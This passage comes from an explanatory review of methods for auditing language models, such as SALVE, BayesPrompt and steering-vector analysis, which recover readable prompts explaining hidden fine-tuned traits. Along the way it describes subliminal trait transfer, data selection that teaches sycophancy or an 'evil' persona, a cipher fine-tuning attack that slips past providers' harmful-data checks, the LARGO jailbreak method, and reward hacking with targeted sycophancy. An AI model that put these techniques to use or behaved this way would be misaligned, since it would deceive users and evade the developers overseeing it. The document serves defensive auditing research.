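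This doesn't contradict the proof, because the original prompt has a divergence of zero and so scores better than its evil twin. GCG never reached it. Surprisingly, the nonsense prompt also scored better than GPT-4's reasonable paraphrase, which an auditor would much prefer. The loss measures how well a prompt reproduces the exact probabilities of the replies, and a question about why stars form leads to differently worded replies than an instruction to describe the process.

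Melamed and colleagues tried two ways of making the strings more readable. Restricting the search to common English tokens removed many of the odd characters but did not significantly improve the fit, and penalising improbable text made the fit worse. Evil twins found for one model can also work on others. When the researchers tested Vicuna's evil twins on other models, GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the top rating to 75% of Gemini Pro's replies and 36% of Claude 3 Haiku's.

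An auditor may still learn something from such a string. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec et al., 2025) examined machine-generated prompts for six models. The last token was often intelligible and had a strong effect. Some of the other tokens were keywords loosely related to the output, though they did not form grammatical sentences, and the rest were filler or could be removed. A string containing "Anthropic" and "praise" would be a useful clue to Contextual Optimism, but the auditor couldn't tell from it who praises whom, or when.

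Even a perfect search can return an odd prompt if the data didn't come from a prompted model. Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, used models of coin flips, which are simple enough for a computer to try every prompt up to a certain length. One model had learned from two kinds of coin, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 70%. The best prompt for making it imitate the second coin is all heads, even though that coin seldom produces such a run. Ten heads in a row make the second coin about 276,000 times as likely as the first, while a more typical sequence of seven heads and three tails makes it only about 340 times as likely. Someone who didn't know what the model had learned from would probably misread the all-heads prompt as a request for heads every time.

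Both prompts almost fully determine which coin the model imitates, so their losses are nearly equal. Wenliang and colleagues found many near-ties like this. The best prompt often changed when they drew a new sample of data, and a larger sample didn't always help.

### Adding a preference for readable text

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, use the term pseudoprompt for a string that predicts an answer at least as well as the real question but is almost impossible as natural text. They argue that searches produce pseudoprompts because they consider only how well a prompt predicts the answer, and ignore how likely anyone would be to write it. Bayes' rule combines the two. For a question q and an answer a,

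P(q | a) = P(a | q) · P(q) / P(a)

Since P(a) is the same for every question, the most probable question is the one that minimises

−log P(a | q) − log P(q)

The first term is the usual loss. The second is low for fluent text, and a language model can compute it from the probabilities of the question's tokens. Suppose a garbled string gives the answer a probability of 0.9 and has a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ as text, while a readable question gives the answer a probability of 0.5 and has a probability of e⁻³⁵ as text. Adding the negative logs gives totals of about 100.1 and 35.7. Lower is better, so the readable question scores much better even though it makes the answer less likely.

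BayesPrompt doesn't look for a single best question. It draws samples using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that explore possibilities through a long series of small random changes:

1. A reverse model, trained on text with its tokens in backward order, reads the answer and writes a first question from its last token to its first.
2. The program proposes an edit. It replaces tokens 60% of the time, inserts one 20% of the time and deletes one 20% of the time. A language model suggests any new tokens from the surrounding text.
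3. It accepts the edit, which turns q into q′, with probability

min(1, [P(a, q′) · Q(q | q′)] / [P(a, q) · Q(q′ | q)])

4. It repeats the last two steps and keeps the final question.

Here P(a, q) is P(a | q) · P(q), and Q(q′ | q) is the chance that the program proposes changing q to q′. The Q terms correct for edits that the program proposes more often than their reversals. The program can accept an edit that lowers P(a, q), which helps it escape dead ends. If the process runs for long enough, it visits each question in proportion to that question's probability given the answer.

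Nando Tezoh and colleagues tested the method on 371 pairs of trivia questions and short answers, using Llama 3.2 with one billion weights. The method's questions were more fluent than those from GCG, GCG with a fluency penalty and another gradient method. They predicted the answer only slightly less well than the real questions. A language model judged the method's question the most plausible in 329 of the 371 cases.

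That comparison overstates BayesPrompt's advantage, because the other methods started from random tokens while BayesPrompt started from a question written by the reverse model. Given the same start, GCG with a fluency penalty came close to BayesPrompt in fluency and fit. The judge was also instructed to consider naturalness and non-English characters, so garbled strings were bound to lose.

A recovered question could be readable but wrong. For example, the original question was about who won the 2018 French Grand Prix, but the recovered one was "who the most professional racing driver is in the current century". Sebastian Vettel is a plausible answer to both, and a short answer like that isn't enough to identify the question. In an audit, the equivalent mistake would be to identify the subject of a hidden behaviour but miss its trigger.

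An auditor would usually have thousands of responses, which would narrow down the possibilities but also weaken the preference for fluent text, because the first term grows with every response while the second stays the same. If a garbled prompt has an average loss per response 0.01 lower than a readable one, its total advantage over 10,000 responses is 100, more than enough to cancel the readable prompt's advantage in the earlier example. The auditor could give fluency more weight, but would then have to decide how much. Favouring fluent text would also count against a correct answer that is strange, such as the three Latin words that make the Gaperon models switch language. BayesPrompt has not been tested on hidden behaviours. Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, instead has the model itself put a learned prompt into words.

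### When no prompt is enough

A perfect search would still fail if no prompt could reproduce the fine-tuning. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues demonstrated this in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), using another model of coin flips, trained on coins with every possible bias. They tried to adapt it with soft prompts, sequences of trained vectors that take the place of words and needn't match any real ones. Six vectors were enough to make the model predict a coin with a 20% bias as well as possible. No soft prompt, even with 25 vectors, could do the same when each sequence of flips was equally likely to come from a 20% coin or an 80% coin. Fine-tuning succeeded, including with LoRA.

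The model uses a prompt as evidence about the coin's bias. More evidence concentrates its probability on a single bias, whereas the task required it to split probability between two very different biases and rule out everything in between. Language models may be less restricted, because a prompt in English can describe two possibilities. But no description helps if the original model lacks the necessary ability. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) constructs datasets that a given one-layer transformer cannot memorise with a soft prompt of any length. It also proves that some sufficiently powerful transformer can approximate any function in a broad class with the right prompt, so the limit depends on the model.

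Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a single prompt can express much less than fine-tuning, and may capture only the most prominent effects. A rare behaviour is especially easy to miss. If 1% of the responses in a dataset show Contextual Optimism, and a sentence describing it lowers the loss on those responses by 0.5, the average loss falls by only 0.005. A sentence about writing style that lowers every response's loss by 0.01 would reduce the average twice as much. Hu and colleagues suggest splitting the data into groups and finding a separate prompt for each.

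When no prompt matches the source exactly, the search still returns the closest one it can find. If the source in the earlier example answered A 90% of the time, and the auditor had the same three prompts, the 0.7 prompt would have the lowest loss, at 0.441. That is lower than the 0.611 it scored when it matched the source exactly, because the new source is more predictable. An auditor therefore can't tell from the loss alone whether a prompt explains the whole change. An auditor who can get token probabilities from the altered model can check by measuring that model's loss on its own answers, which here would be 0.325. The prompt's loss is 0.116 higher, and this gap measures the part of the behaviour that the prompt leaves out.

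## How is a readable prompt recovered in practice?

The search method SALVE avoids most of the gibberish that other searches return, because the model proposes the wording. Hu and colleagues tested their method on data from subliminal learning experiments, such as the lists of numbers that pass on a love of cats. A person can read all of this data without learning anything about the hidden trait.

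### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues first described subliminal learning in 2025. The cat-loving model, called the teacher, writes the lists, and another model, called the student, is fine-tuned on them. The student starts as a copy of the teacher without the system prompt. After fine-tuning, it names cats as its favourite animal more often than a control student fine-tuned on lists from an unprompted teacher.

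*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment with new traits and models. After fine-tuning on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. For some animals, including elephants and dogs, the effect was reversed in Qwen.

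The numbers look ordinary. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish between control lists and lists from a teacher model with a preference for pandas. Given one list of each kind, it would pick the right one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that filtering training data by meaning may not be enough to control what a student model inherits. In Anthropic's blind audit, the teams with the training data could find documents containing the answer, but the data here has no such documents.

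The information must still be in the lists, because the student learns from it. The teacher's prompt slightly changes the probability of each number. Suppose a typical list is 5% more probable with the cat prompt than without it. Nobody could see that difference in a single list, but over 10,000 lists the difference in log probability adds up to 10,000 × log 1.05, or about 488, which is far too large to be chance. A program that can compute these probabilities can search for the prompt that makes the lists most probable.

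### How SALVE works

SALVE uses the original model throughout, without changing its weights. It first trains a soft prompt of 128 vectors in place of the system prompt. The vectors start as random numbers, and 2,500 steps of gradient descent adjust them to minimise the dataset loss. Gradient descent works well here because it can change a vector by a tiny amount, whereas a word can only be replaced with another word.

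The trained soft prompt is a set of vectors that fits the data but that nobody can read. Replacing each vector with the nearest real token gives a mostly meaningless string. SALVE instead keeps the soft prompt in place and uses four requests to get the model to repeat its system prompt. One is "Reply with your system prompt in double quotes and nothing else." SALVE also supplies the answer's opening quotation mark, so the model only has to continue from there.

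This works surprisingly often, even on a model with one billion weights, though researchers don't understand well why it does. It also fails often. The model may give a stock answer such as "You are a helpful assistant", or repeat the request. SALVE therefore builds the prompt one sentence at a time with a beam search, which keeps several unfinished candidates and drops the rest:

1. The model writes 16 possible next sentences for each of the four prompts kept so far, all of which are empty at the start.
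2. The program takes away the soft prompt, uses each of the 64 candidates as an ordinary system prompt, and computes its loss on a fixed set of 256 training examples.
3. It keeps the four candidates with the lowest loss and repeats the process, for up to 12 rounds.
4. It returns the text with the lowest loss from any round, even if later rounds made it longer.

For example, "You are a helpful assistant" predicts the cat-lover's numbers poorly, so the search soon replaces it with a sentence about loving cats. The search can drop it early because the loss of the first few sentences generally predicts the loss of the whole prompt.

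The soft prompt only supplies suggestions. The score depends only on how well the words predict the data, so a fluent but irrelevant sentence doesn't score higher for having come from a good soft prompt. But the search can't return a sentence that the model never suggests.

SALVE builds on LARGO, a 2025 method for writing prompts that get around a model's safety training. Like SALVE, LARGO trains a soft prompt and asks the model to put it into words. It then uses those words as the starting point for a new soft prompt and repeats the cycle. LARGO was designed to produce fluent text because garbled attacks are easy to filter out, and it wasn't intended as an interpretability tool.

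### Eighteen prompts out of twenty

Hu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B to make four datasets, each for a teacher that loved a different animal (cats, dogs, eagles or owls). Each dataset had 10,000 lists of numbers. They ran every search method five times on each dataset, so each method had 20 chances to name an animal.

The table's last column gives the share of answers that named the right animal when the original model was given the prompt and asked for its favourite. Lower losses are better.

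| Prompt | How the search works | Loss | Runs naming the animal | Answers naming the animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True prompt | – | 0.410 | – | 98% |
| SALVE | Verbalised soft prompt, beam search | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |
| SALVE without beam search | Best of many complete verbalisations | 0.441 | 18 of 20 | 86% |
| LARGO | Verbalised soft prompt, repeated cycle | 0.445 | 17 of 20 | 80% |
| GBDA | Learns probabilities for the token at each position | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
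| PGD | Trains vectors while pulling them towards real tokens | 0.461 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| GCG | Swaps tokens, guided by gradients | 0.470 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| AutoDAN | Builds text from left to right, with a fluency term | 0.511 | 0 of 20 | 6% |
| Qwen's default prompt | – | 0.516 | – | 5% |
| GCG with fluency penalty | As GCG | 0.517 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| No prompt | – | 0.523 | – | 4% |
| OPRO | GPT-5.4-mini proposes prompts after seeing scores | 0.551 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
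| GBDA with fluency penalty | As GBDA | 0.558 | 0 of 20 | 8% |

None of the seven methods that work without verbalising a soft prompt named the animal, but three of them found prompts that fit the data much better than Qwen's default. GBDA closed about 60% of the gap in fit between the default prompt and the true one, compared with about 75% for SALVE. GBDA's best prompt for the cat data was a garbled string that included "Animals likes" and "mentally loving". Some of its words are related to the right subject, as Rakotonirina and colleagues found with other machine-generated prompts, but nothing in it refers to cats. GBDA's strings also barely changed which animal the model preferred, so they must have captured something else about how the prompted teacher writes numbers.

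With OPRO, GPT-5.4-mini read examples from the data and wrote sensible prompts such as "You are a strict numeric puzzle solver". These prompts described the task correctly but fit the data worse than the default prompt. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG or GBDA made their prompts more natural but removed their improvement in fit.

The other methods did better when the trait was visible in the data. In a separate test, the teacher's prompt restricted it to the digits 6 and 7. OPRO described the rule in all five runs and GCG mentioned the digits in four of five, while SALVE and LARGO again succeeded every time. An auditor can therefore try simpler methods first if the behaviour might show in the training examples, since verbalising a soft prompt is most useful when the examples show no sign of it.

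SALVE's advantage over LARGO is small. Its prompts fit slightly better, but one extra success in 20 could easily be chance. An earlier version of the comparison made LARGO look worse because Hu and colleagues had not tuned it enough. The comparison with the methods that produce gibberish was slightly uneven, because Hu and colleagues limited GCG, GBDA and PGD to the length of the true prompt, about 30 tokens, while SALVE could use up to 256. SALVE took about an hour and a half per run on one graphics processor, which was less computing time than those methods needed.

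The best-fitting prompt can also be readable and wrong. In five attempts on the owl data, LARGO's lowest-loss prompt was about "the beauty and elegance of cats", although two of the other four named owls. An auditor who kept only the lowest-loss prompt would have reported the wrong animal. SALVE's best-fitting prompt named the right animal on all four datasets.

Qwen's default settings exclude unlikely tokens and discourage repetition, so the data did not meet all the conditions of the proof that the true prompt fits best. The true prompt still had a lower average loss than any prompt the searches found. All four true prompts stated a strong preference outright, in the same few sentences with only the animal changed, so the experiment doesn't show how often SALVE would recover a subtler instruction or one that applies only to certain users.

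### Evidence about the data, before any training

SALVE needs the training data and the original model's weights. It doesn't need the fine-tuned model, so a developer can run it before training starts. This also means a recovered prompt describes what is in the data, which the fine-tuned model may not have learned.

Hu and colleagues compared what SALVE recovered with what the student learned in four models: Qwen2.5-7B, OLMo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each model served as its own teacher and student. The two Llama students' preferences hardly changed, but SALVE reliably recovered the animals from their training data too. An auditor would therefore have been wrong to treat those prompts as descriptions of the fine-tuned Llama models.

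The usual training method, which trains LoRA adapters on the model's internal layers, was part of the reason. Hu and colleagues suspected that this was a poor way to learn something equivalent to a system prompt. They tried adding 16 random tokens or a string of emojis to the student's system prompt during both training and testing, which may provide somewhere to store the new instruction. Separately, they tried training only the embedding matrix, which holds each vocabulary token's vector. Both changes produced clear subliminal learning in the Llama models.

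The Llama results show that a model can look resistant under one training recipe and learn the trait under another. Ministral hardly learned any traits, so van der Weijden and colleagues suggest that the vulnerability may be avoidable. Ministral may really be resistant, or it might learn the traits under a different recipe. A developer therefore has a reason to avoid a dataset in which SALVE finds an unexpected trait, even when a trial fine-tune seems harmless.

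Real training data would rarely consist entirely of one teacher's output. Hu and colleagues replaced varying fractions of the Qwen data with random numbers or numbers from an unprompted teacher. As they diluted the data, SALVE kept naming the animal until about the point where the student stopped acquiring the preference.

An auditor who has the altered model but no training data could collect the model's answers and search for a prompt that fits them. The main experiment does essentially this, since its data consists of answers from a prompted teacher. The search is less reliable when the teacher's preference comes from a steering vector instead of a prompt. The collected answers may also miss behaviour that appears only under rare triggers. For example, lists of numbers from the Contextual Optimism model might contain no trace of how it treats Anthropic researchers.

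### Selecting ordinary data to teach a trait

The number lists are artificial, and a developer could refuse to train on them. Logit-Linear Selection, a method that Aden-Ali and colleagues published in 2026, poses a more realistic danger. It picks examples from an existing dataset instead of writing new ones, so every example is genuine and the trait comes only from which examples are picked.

The collection consists of preference pairs. Each has a question x, a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻, and developers use such pairs to train a model towards the better answers. Logit-Linear Selection scores a pair by how much a chosen system prompt, s, increases a model's preference for the better answer:

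w(s) = [log p(y⁺ | x, s) − log p(y⁻ | x, s)] − [log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)]

Suppose the model is normally equally likely to give either answer, but is three times as likely to give y⁺ as y⁻ when told to be evil. The pair then scores log 3, or about 1.1. Neither answer needs to be evil. The method adjusts the scores for length and keeps the highest-scoring pairs.

Hu and colleagues used OLMo 2 1B to score 740,000 pairs from the public Tulu 2.5 collection and kept the top 25,000 for each of two prompts. One told the model to be extremely sycophantic, which means flattering users and agreeing with whatever they believe. The other told it to be evil and to want humans to suffer. Training on the selected pairs increased the corresponding trait in OLMo 2 1B and in four unrelated models, compared with training on 25,000 random pairs.

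To search for the prompt, SALVE needs a different loss. It uses the one from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way to train on such pairs:

L(s) = average of −log σ(β·w(s)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Hu and colleagues set the constant β to 0.08. A prompt that makes no difference gives w = 0 for every pair and a loss of log 2, or 0.693. SALVE's prompts reached an average loss of 0.567 on the sycophancy data and 0.558 on the evil data.

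Claude Sonnet 5 read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about what training on the data would do. A second copy judged whether any guess was right. Hu and colleagues repeated this ten times for each prompt and ran SALVE three times for each of the five models.

| Method | Sycophancy: share of correct audits | Evil: share of correct audits |
|---|---|---|
| SALVE | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| SALVE without beam search | 0.46 | 0.44 |
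| LARGO, best of three settings for each trait | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The prompts recovered from the evil data were often blunt, including one in which the model's "sole purpose is to deliver maximum suffering to others". Recovery worked even when different models were used to select the data and to search for the prompt, a case that the proof about the true prompt doesn't cover. LARGO did at least as well as SALVE on sycophancy despite a higher loss, so a small improvement in fit doesn't always make a prompt more informative.

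Repeated runs could return completely different prompts. For OLMo 2 1B, one run on the sycophancy data returned a prompt about blind loyalty and agreeing with everything, which led to a correct guess every time. Another run returned a prompt for mean remarks, which never led to a correct guess. Some prompts contained invented details, such as being judgemental about carbohydrates. An auditor therefore needs several runs and has to work out which parts of the prompts come from the data.

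Hu and colleagues ran the same search on the random pairs to check for false alarms. Almost all the prompts were generic, and the guesser almost never named either trait after reading them. The exception was a run that returned an empty prompt, where the guesser still suggested sycophancy in four of ten attempts. The generic prompts scored close to zero, so luck can't explain the high scores, though it could explain some of the low ones.

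### Harmful training data in code

Some companies that let customers fine-tune their models check the training data for harmful content. In 2024, Halawi and colleagues described a way around these checks. The attacker first teaches the model a cipher with harmless examples, then fine-tunes it on harmful requests and answers written in that cipher. The model then answers dangerous questions when they are written in the cipher but usually refuses them in plain English, so ordinary safety tests would miss the change.

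Hu and colleagues reproduced the attack on Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma 4 31B with four ciphers. Three replaced letters with other symbols, and the fourth hid each word of the message at the end of a line of poetry. The first stage used 20,000 harmless examples and the second only 317 harmful ones.

For this test, the search used the model from the end of the first stage, which could already read the cipher. For every combination of model and cipher, at least one of four runs returned a prompt that contained harmful instructions or mentioned a harmful topic. One Qwen prompt began by describing the model as "not bound by ethics, morals, or laws". As a control, Hu and colleagues repeated the search with the original models, which could not read the cipher. The resulting prompts were generic in all but one case.

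The results for Gemma were harder to interpret because many of its prompts told the model to refuse harmful requests, the opposite of what the data taught. Hu and colleagues think Gemma's safety training affected how it put the soft prompt into words. They counted these prompts as references to harmful topics. That is reasonable if the goal is to alert a person to look more closely, but someone who took the prompts literally would conclude that the customer was making the model safer.

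The published Qwen prompts reveal the harmful aim but not the cipher. The company would know about the cipher anyway, because it has the data. An auditor who saw only the recovered text would know what the model had learned to do, but not how to trigger it.

### Training a translator

SALVE relies on an ability the model already has, whereas Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to turn soft prompts into words. This training requires many soft prompts whose meaning is already known, so they first created thousands of soft prompts, each trained on a separate task, and paired each with a description of its task.

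Their first translator was trained on 5,500 invented classification tasks with five labels each. On new tasks of this kind, it named 80% of the correct labels on average. For a task with the labels drums, pianos, violins, flutes and guitars, it listed all five but added the harp, cello and banjo. An earlier method, InSPEcT, feeds the soft prompt's activations back into the untrained model and asks for a description. It named none of the correct labels on these tasks.

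The second translator was trained on a more varied set of 539 tasks, such as summarising a text or writing a question. Its descriptions were closer to the real instructions than InSPEcT's, but the resemblance was often loose. When Kongsomjit and colleagues prompted the original model with these descriptions, it achieved on average 32% of its performance with the soft prompts.

A trained translator can recover part of what a soft prompt does, but most of the effect is lost. The translator may be failing to capture the rest, or words may be unable to express it, and we can't tell which from the 32% figure. Unlike SALVE, the translator doesn't check its text against the data, and scoring several translations by their loss on the data might improve the result. Kongsomjit and colleagues also used ordinary tasks with known descriptions, so a hidden behaviour could be unlike anything in the translator's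 training.

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained soft prompts that helped a model find objects in unfamiliar kinds of pictures, such as aerial photographs. The model then described what it was looking for in each training image, and a further step condensed the descriptions into one instruction, which worked about as well as the best prompt from a dedicated search. The study also repeated the procedure without the soft prompt to see how much of the instruction the model would have written anyway. The same comparison would help an auditor separate a recovered prompt's real content from the model's default output.

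### Optimising a prompt instead of training

A developer could also improve the model's instructions directly instead of fine-tuning it. Biddulph and Carroll, in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026), tried this as an alternative to reinforcement learning, which trains a model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning often leads to reward hacking, where the model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. The learned exploit is then stored in the model's weights, where it is hard to find.

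Biddulph and Carroll used GEPA, an existing prompt optimiser. One language model attempts many tasks with a given system prompt. A second model reads the attempts and their scores and writes a better system prompt. GEPA repeats this process, keeping the prompts that score best. Any new strategy has to appear in the text of the prompt, where a person can read it.

They built three environments with deliberate flaws in the scoring:

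- In Hinted MMLU, half of a set of multiple-choice questions came with a hint towards a wrong answer, and the model scored points for following the hint.
- In Targeted Sycophancy, the model scored points for confirming the false beliefs of users who had trusted AI advice uncritically in the past, and for correcting sceptical users.
- In Word Chain, the model linked words through common phrases and then criticised its own work. Another language model graded the result and could be talked out of noticing mistakes, so confident self-praise scored well.

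In all three, most of the optimised prompts that caused frequent reward hacking described it explicitly. Models trained by reinforcement learning to cheat at similar rates mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. The difference was especially clear in Targeted Sycophancy. One optimised prompt told the model to look up how the user had treated earlier advice, then to "DEBUNK" the beliefs of sceptics and "VALIDATE" those of believers. The trained models very rarely mentioned treating the two groups differently. Like Contextual Optimism, this behaviour depends on who the user is, and here the prompt stated both the behaviour and the condition.

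GEPA and OPRO take the same general approach, in which a language model reads examples and scores and proposes a new prompt. OPRO failed on the number lists, but GEPA succeeded on the scored conversations, probably because the data differed. A reader can work out from the conversations that flattering trusting users raises the score, but can't tell from lists of numbers that their author loves cats. The test with the digits 6 and 7 also supports this explanation.

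A readable prompt is also easy to correct. When Biddulph and Carroll removed the instructions that described cheating, the model cheated less and did better on the real task. Some of the remaining text still led to cheating indirectly. In one case, a list of suggested jargon, including "Quantum" and "Surveillance", tended to make the model support users' delusions even without an instruction to do so.

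The main limitation for an auditor is that an optimised prompt may not match what training would have produced. In two of the three environments, no prompt scored as well as reinforcement learning. Showing GEPA examples from a model already trained by reinforcement learning narrowed the gap, even without the model's reasoning. Using answers alone is closer to an audit, because the aim is to describe an existing model's strategy from its outputs.

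The prompt may also omit anything the original model already does. In an early version of Word Chain, the model often skipped the self-criticism before any optimisation, so GEPA could gain little by adding an instruction to skip it. Biddulph and Carroll noticed this and changed the task to require a list of possible faults. With a real task, a developer might read the prompt, find no mention of cheating and wrongly conclude that the scoring had no flaw.

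## Can a steering vector be described in words?

A steering vector changes a model's behaviour without a prompt or any change to its weights, so an auditor has no original text to recover. The auditor can still try to describe the vector's effect in words, either by searching for a prompt that has the same effect or by interpreting the vector itself.

Developers usually make a steering vector by subtracting a model's average activations over one set of prompts from its average over a contrasting set. For example, one set could contain requests for frank answers and the other requests for flattering ones. Averaging over many prompts largely cancels out their individual topics.

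A provider could add such a vector whenever its model runs. Steering vectors also matter to auditors because some fine-tuning has much the same effect as adding one. In those cases, describing the vector would describe most of what the model learned from fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning that acts like a steering vector

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks that never state what the model is supposed to learn. In one task, the model learned to choose the riskier of two options (or the safer one, in another version) from examples that didn't label either option as risky or safe. It could then report its own attitude to risk. A LoRA adapter on one well-chosen layer worked as well as adapters on every layer.

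An adapter can add a different vector at every token. To see whether this one did, Wang and colleagues recorded the vectors it added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. They compared the vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Almost every pair scored close to 1 or −1, so the adapter was adding vectors along a single direction. The other tasks gave similar results.

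They then averaged an adapter's additions into one "natural steering vector" and used it in place of the adapter. In a task where the model had to work out what an unnamed function computes, the vector gave the original model some of the ability the adapter had given it, but less reliably.

One way to read a steering vector is with the logit lens, which shows the words the vector makes more likely. For the model trained to avoid risk, the top ten included "cautious", "cautions" and words for "reduce" in several languages, but also the unrelated word "clarinet". Someone could guess the behaviour from that list. The words for the vectors from the other tasks made no sense, although those vectors also changed what the model could do.

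The number lists that pass on a love of cats seem to work in a similar way. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measured two vectors, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B:

v_teacher = average of [h_original(cat prompt + x) − h_original(neutral prompt + x)]

v_student = average of [h_student(neutral prompt + x) − h_original(neutral prompt + x)]

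The teacher's vector is the average change that the cat prompt makes to the original model's activations, and the student's vector is the average change that fine-tuning makes. During training, the student's vector came to point in nearly the same direction as the teacher's. For a student trained on ordinary numbers, the similarity stayed at about 0.1.

Blank and colleagues also tested whether these vectors cause the behaviour. Adding the student's vector to the original model made it favour cats, and undoing the change fine-tuning had made along that direction removed over half of the student's preference. They repeated the tests with a teacher that had been fine-tuned, rather than prompted, to favour cats. Its student named cats in 19.2% of answers. Adding the student's vector to the original model produced 58% of that preference, and removing the vector from the student eliminated over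 80% of it.

A single vector captures only part of a prompt's effect. Adding the cat-loving teacher's vector to the original model lowered its loss on that teacher's numbers from 0.727 to 0.682, about 32% of the improvement from using the real prompt. Some vectors also have no meaning to describe. When Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random vectors, students learned those vectors too, but acquired no recognisable trait.

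It is less clear how well this account fits models fine-tuned on all their weights. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, animal preferences passed to students through LoRA but not through full fine-tuning. However, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, transferred biases through full fine-tuning, using teachers steered with trained vectors. All these experiments taught a single trait or fact, and the changes in a model that learned several behaviours at once might not reduce to one direction.

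### Why no prompt produces the same activations

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, with probability 1, no prompt can put a model into the same internal state as steering does.

A model accepts a finite number of prompts up to its maximum length, and each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and token. These activations are isolated points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Steering adds a vector v to one of them, and the result is extremely unlikely to exactly match the activation from any other prompt.

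To make this precise, Mishra and colleagues consider the squared distance between the steered activation and the activation from some other prompt:

g(θ) = ‖h_other(θ) − (h(θ) + v(θ))‖²

Here θ stands for the model's weights. The other prompt matches only if g is zero. Mishra and colleagues then adapt the proof that different prompts almost surely lead to different activations, which also covers trained models. Like the activations, g depends very smoothly on the weights (it is an analytic function), so it is zero either everywhere or only on a vanishingly small set of weights. They rule out the first possibility by constructing, for each case, weights that make g nonzero.

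In practice, the vector isn't random, because the developer computes it from the model's own activations. Mishra and colleagues prove this case separately, assuming that the contrasting prompts vary in length and that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. Chat models usually put the same opening tokens before every prompt, which breaks the second assumption, but this probably doesn't matter because shared tokens tend to cancel in the subtraction. Someone could also design a vector to match another prompt's activation at one token, but the match would almost surely fail at the next.

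Experiments on small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models illustrated the result, using one vector that suppresses refusals and another that gives the model an evil persona. An existing algorithm recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeping the one whose activations match, then moving to the next position. It recovered every prompt from normal activations, but with steered activations it found no match for even the first token of any prompt in any model.

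Mishra and colleagues then made the algorithm accept the nearest token at each position. This usually returned the user's own prompt. For example, a model steered to be evil answered an innocent question about getting ahead at work with advice that included sabotaging other people. The algorithm reconstructed that question, which the model answered normally without steering.

A made-up example with two-number activations shows how this can happen. Suppose "career" has the activation (10, 0), "garden" has (0, 10), and the steering vector is (2, 2). Steering moves "career" to (12, 2), which is 2.8 from its original position and 14.4 from "garden". A vector five times as strong moves it to (20, 10), which is 14.1 from "career" and 20 from "garden", so "career" is still nearer. Because the vector doesn't point from one word towards the other, making it stronger never changes which word is nearest.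 An auditor who relied on this reconstruction would learn what the user typed but nothing about the steering. The algorithm also assumes that the prompt is as long as the user's, so there is no room for an added instruction.

### The same behaviour from different activations

The proof is about exact equality, and it applies even to a random vector too small to ever change a word of the model's output. It therefore doesn't rule out a prompt that produces nearly the same activations, or the same behaviour in a different way. Mishra and colleagues leave near-matches for future work.

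Their experiments suggest that similar behaviour can come from different activations. They gave the unsteered Llama up to 64 examples of the steered model complying with requests it would normally refuse. With 32 or more examples, Llama often complied too, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. When they told Llama to copy a steered answer, it did so word for word, but its activations again differed from the steered ones.

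Biddulph and Carroll had less success finding instructions that reproduced the steered answers. The prompt optimiser they used, GEPA, produced a prompt that told the model to comply and gave it the opening of the steered answer, but the model still refused. Short soft prompts didn't work either. These were preliminary tests, and refusal is a hard case because developers train models to resist instructions of this kind. A prompt might more easily reproduce the effect of a vector for flattery.

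Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, help to explain why prompting and steering leave different activations. They ran models on the same answers with and without an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic, and subtracted the activations at each token. The instruction had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. They therefore made the strength depend on the activation:

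h′ = h + α·ReLU(w·h + b)·z

Here z is the steering direction, α sets the overall strength, and training determines w and b. This version steered models better than existing activation-based methods. It assumes that a prompt pushes activations in a single direction, which Heyman and Vandeputte say isn't true of every instruction. When the assumption is roughly true, a prompt and a steering vector can push activations in the same direction but by different amounts at each token, so the activations they produce never match.

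Hu and colleagues tested whether a search can find a prompt for a steered model. They trained steering vectors on 50 examples of naming a given animal as a favourite, used them to steer teachers that wrote lists of numbers, and ran SALVE on the lists. Across three models and nine animals, with four runs for each combination, SALVE's final prompt named the animal in 22 of 108 runs. It had succeeded in 18 of 20 with prompted teachers.

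In another 36 runs, SALVE tried a prompt that named the animal but chose a different one because it fitted the numbers better. No prompt produced this data, so the proof that the true prompt fits best doesn't apply, and a generic prompt can fit better than one that names the animal. Hu and colleagues suspect that this reflects limits on what a single prompt can express. In the remaining 50 runs, SALVE never tried a prompt that named the animal.

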